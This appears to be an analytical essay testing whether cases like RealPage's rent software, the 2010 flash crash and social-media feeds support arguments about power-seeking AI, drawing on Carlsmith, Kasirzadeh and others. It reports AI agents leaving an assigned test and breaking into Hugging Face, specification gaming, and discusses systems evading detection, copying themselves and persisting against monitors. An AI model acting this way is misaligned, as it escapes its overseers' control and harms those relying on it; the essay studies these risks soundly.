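RealPage's software only recommended rents, but it ended up affecting household budgets, city laws and promises in a presidential campaign. Someone who worries about power-seeking AI could build an argument on cases like this one:

1. Software with narrow goals has had effects far outside its own market.
2. A more capable AI system could use the same channels on purpose.
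3. Power that such a system gained in one domain would therefore not stay there.

The conclusion would support Carlsmith's doubt that people could keep a misaligned system in a contained domain for long. The starting point is largely true, but there is much less evidence for the steps from there to the conclusion.

### From accidents to deliberate use

The effects spread much further in some cases than in others. The 2010 flash crash stayed almost entirely within financial markets, while suspicions about TikTok contributed to a national election being annulled.

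The programs couldn't have planned any of this. Carlsmith worries mainly about systems with what he calls strategic awareness. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves but lacks this awareness, because its model of the world covers only the Go board. The software in these cases was even less able to plan. The fund's selling program in 2010 counted the trades of the previous minute, and the simulated sellers that Calvano and colleagues studied responded only to the last two prices. Neither could have chosen a news report or an election as a channel, because neither could represent one.

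But people have used some of these channels deliberately, as Myanmar's army did on Facebook and Georgescu's supporters did on TikTok. Neither group owned the platform it used, and a capable AI system could presumably do something similar.

An action can have a large effect without having the effect one wants. Georgescu's supporters wanted him to become president, but the court annulled the election and officials kept him out of the rerun. An AI system that caused something similar would have changed a country without gaining any power over it. A system that forecast better might avoid the mistake, but it would have to predict how judges, rivals and voters would react to one another.

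Some kinds of power are also easier to move between domains than others. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean whatever helps many different agents pursue many different goals. Money fits that definition well, and the founders of two trading firms could turn part of their fortunes into large political donations. RealPage's influence over rents, which comes from advising landlords, is of little use for anything else. An AI system that made money in financial markets would therefore have more power to use elsewhere than one that recommended rents, provided that neither its owner nor a bank stopped it from spending the money.

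### Why control stayed behind

In these cases, neither the software nor its owner took over decisions in another domain. The programs never tried to, so their failure to gain control is weak evidence about a system that would try. The companies that owned them are stronger evidence. Amazon and RealPage had money, lawyers and good reasons to extend their influence, but they gained little control outside the markets they were already in. A misaligned AI system might not share a company's reasons for restraint, such as the fear of fines or of losing customers. But unlike a company, an AI system can't own property or go to court in its own name.

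An example of control that did spread has to come from outside software. Chin compares a sudden AI takeover to the coup in Chile on 11 September 1973. The armed forces coordinated in secret, overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, and set up a dictatorship that lasted 17 years. Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44% only six months earlier, but this support did not protect his government from the armed forces. The coup shows that an organised group with enough power in one domain can take over others, and that this can be very hard to reverse. But people carried out the entire coup, and they had armed force, which is unusually easy to turn into political control and has no equivalent in a pricing algorithm.

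Research on AI systems themselves used to have a similar gap. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system does what its instructions literally reward without achieving what its designers wanted. In one example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program went round in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, and never headed for the finish line, because circling earned the most points. Facebook's points for comments had a similar flaw, since they also rewarded arguments.

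Hadshar, however, found no public example of an AI system seeking power in a misaligned way, and concluded that the evidence for an existential risk was worrying but inconclusive. The cases from trading, feeds and pricing are similarly limited, because they are evidence that goals can go wrong, but not that software will try to gain control. More recently, in July 2026, OpenAI agents themselves left their assigned test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by outside evaluators.

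### Passive damage and systems that resist

People stopped or reversed many of the effects in these cases, but that may be harder with AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith contrasts such systems with plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, where the damage is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would also try to spread and to avoid the people containing it, possibly with more intelligence than they have. Carlsmith thinks systems that don't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but that people can limit it more easily because such systems won't defend the power they have.

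All the software in these cases was passive in this sense. The program selling E-minis in 2010 did nothing to prevent the five-second pause. When Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, the formula didn't resist. RealPage fought its critics in court, but its software can't hide its code from the monitor. Success in controlling programs like these is therefore weak evidence that people could stop a system that resists. Carlsmith contrasts a laboratory that notices its system opening a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down with one whose system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

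Even passive software wasn't always easy to correct. Landlords used pricing software for years before a news story drew wide attention to it, and on X, switching the algorithm off didn't detectably change the opinions of people who had been using it.

The same contrast also suggests that the cases show the least that a power-seeking system could do. If software can raise rents or shift opinions without trying to influence anything outside its market, then a system that was trying should be able to do at least as much through the same channels. It could also keep trying. Suppose that each attempt to extend influence into another domain has a chance *s* of succeeding, and that after each failure people have a chance *c* of catching the system and stopping it for good. The chance *P* that it eventually succeeds is then

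*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)*P*, which gives *P* = *s* / (1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)).

With *s* at 5%, the results are:

| Chance of catching the system after each failure | Chance that it eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 84% |

In this sketch, a single accident would have a 5% chance of spreading. A system that kept trying would do only slightly better against alert opponents, but would probably succeed against inattentive ones. How often past accidents spread is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent system could achieve. The sketch leaves out learning, which could help either the system or its opponents.

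These cases give a minimum for how far effects can travel through these channels, but not for how much control a hostile AI system would end up with, because people may respond to it differently. Drivers put up with paying a cent or two more per litre, and few of them would know that software was responsible. A government that discovered an AI system working against it would probably react much faster and more harshly.

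Carlsmith expects some "warning shots", in which weaker systems misbehave first and give people time to prepare, but he doesn't think these will necessarily be enough. A fix may remove only the behaviour that people noticed, much as the trading pauses that followed the 2010 crash covered American shares but not currencies. Training that penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will catch, so warnings could become rarer even if the problem remained. Some developers may also go ahead despite the warnings. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and formed a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions remained a problem decades later.

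### When people make the decisions

Nearly every time effects spread beyond a market, a person made a choice. A CNBC employee typed the false tariff headline into a banner, Romanian judges annulled an election, and Amazon's rivals wrote the rules that made their software match its prices. One could conclude that these cases have little to do with software that acts for itself, because they are about people using software.

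That is a fair description of what happened, but a capable AI system might also gain influence through people's choices. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food for designing vaccines or political strategies. Even if everyone knew that the chimpanzees would seize power if they got the chance, people would still be tempted to use them during a pandemic or a close election, and a candidate who refused might lose to one who didn't. People would give the chimpanzees influence each time they chose to use them.

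People can also stop deciding without anyone forcing them to. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people no longer meaningfully oversee it. RealPage's automatic acceptance of rents was a small step towards the passive kind, because a manager who had switched it on no longer had to approve each rent.

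But the manager could switch it off again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that handing over decisions doesn't amount to disempowerment while people can still overrule or replace a system and have institutions that can change the arrangement. Landlords, platform owners and governments kept all of these options. These cases therefore differ from a takeover in that people made the decisions, and that difference would matter less only if refusing the software's help became so damaging that hardly anyone could do it.

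### The algorithms nobody studies

Each of these cases also attracted attention because something seemed to have gone wrong or spread, so they are not a representative sample. Journalists and economists never look at most of the programs that companies use to set prices, order posts and place trades. Small price drops that end within seconds rarely become case studies either. Suppose there were 10,000 such programs and eight had serious effects outside their markets. The true rate would be 0.08%, but someone who had read only about those eight would think it was 100%.

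Some studies avoid this problem by comparing many sites or users, and they often find no effect. Pricing software didn't raise margins at German petrol stations without competitors nearby, and switching Facebook users to a chronological feed didn't measurably change their political attitudes. But those studies, too, covered software that people already suspected of causing harm. To estimate how often influence spreads, researchers would need to choose which programs to study before knowing their effects.

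A partial reply is that some effects seem local only because nobody has looked for them. Researchers couldn't see the cost of speed races in London until they obtained records of failed orders. A better reply is that a power-seeking system wouldn't choose its channels at random. It would need only one that works, however many don't. Even a single well-documented case shows that a channel exists, and a capable system could look for the best ones.

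Because of the selection problem, these cases can support the claim that influence can spread, but not that it usually does. A way for effects to spread is also only part of a route to lasting power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that evidence for one step in a pathway doesn't automatically support the others, and that it takes much more to show that a loss would be permanent than to show that AI could cause severe disruption.

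### Losing control without a takeover

Some researchers think people could lose control of their future even if no AI system sought power. These cases may seem more relevant to that concern, since the software in them did not seek power.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In the accumulative case, a small disturbance spreads through connected systems and feedback amplifies it until the whole system crosses a threshold. One of her examples of how a disturbance can spread is a small trading error that sets off a chain of automated responses.

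The 2010 crash resembles the early part of this process, but the market recovered. For disruptions to accumulate, each one has to leave society weaker than before. Suppose a society has 100 points of resilience and each shock removes 3. If it regains only 2 points before the next shock, it will have none left after about 100 shocks, but if it regains all 3, it can withstand such shocks indefinitely.

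The cases differ on whether disruptions leave institutions stronger or weaker. Circuit breakers may have left the American stock market better protected than it was before the crash, but Romania's annulled election gave losing candidates an argument they can use again. Kasirzadeh's main illustration of a collapse is set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and combines these job losses with manipulation, surveillance, security threats and the loss of rights. This thought experiment can explain how such a collapse might happen but can't show how likely it is.

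Chin treats the 2010 crash as a historical precedent for gradual loss of control. The market collapsed within minutes, but automated trading had taken years to become established, so a slow change can make a sudden failure possible. Chin acknowledges that the crash killed no one and took away no human autonomy. This seriously weakens it as a precedent. In Chin's scenario, AI also takes over people's jobs until they can't afford basic necessities, and the crash provides no evidence about that. The crash is a better precedent for the narrower claim that a market can come to depend on programs whose combined behaviour nobody has tested.

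*Gradual Disempowerment* is about a deeper change, in which the economy and the state stop depending on people. That dependence is still strong, since about 70% of American GDP is consumer spending and about 60% goes to labour. The paper's closest historical comparison is with states funded by oil or similar income, which depend less on taxes and whose citizens tend to have less influence.

The paper also argues that an attempt to solve the problem in one system can move it to another, such as from the economy to politics. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and uses the money to support everyone who has lost a job. People can still buy food, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

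Trading, feeds and pricing can't yet test this argument, which is about what would happen if people lost their influence, because those markets still need people. Landlords need tenants who can pay, and parties need votes. Tenants could sue RealPage and elect councillors who would ban its software. According to the paper, people have so far handed only a small share of economic choices to algorithms, for tasks such as trading and product recommendations. Oil states make the concern plausible, but they aren't a full test either, because they still need human soldiers and officials.

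### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* consider only feedback that makes the situation worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although history is full of conflict and unexpected turns. Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they believe about a technology, just as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. In Romania, for example, the court acted on a belief about TikTok that the evidence didn't establish.

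Opposition did appear in many of these cases, including RealPage's. But Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair, because *Gradual Disempowerment* considers whether people would notice and coordinate, and argues that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Kasirzadeh also allows for temporary recoveries. The disagreement is about whether resistance would be strong enough. Resistance can also do damage, as Romania's annulment did by discarding millions of valid votes.

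Recommender systems might make effective resistance harder. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, call such influences risk factors, meaning conditions that make a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with without being catastrophes themselves. A war between great powers is a standard example because it could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. They suggest that feeds increase polarisation, which makes politicians less willing to compromise and laws against serious dangers harder to pass. False information could also make people less willing to wear masks or get vaccinated in a pandemic.

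Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present these links as a hypothesis, and the experiments on feeds support only part of it. Showing people more hostile posts made them slightly colder towards the other party, but X's own algorithm had no measurable effect of that kind. The European parties' complaints about Facebook suggest that feeds also affect politicians.

There is much less evidence that polarisation caused by feeds stops governments from acting. The RealPage case is a small counterexample, since the Justice Department sued under Biden and settled under Trump. But high rents are easier to agree on than vaccines, because tenants of both parties have to pay them.
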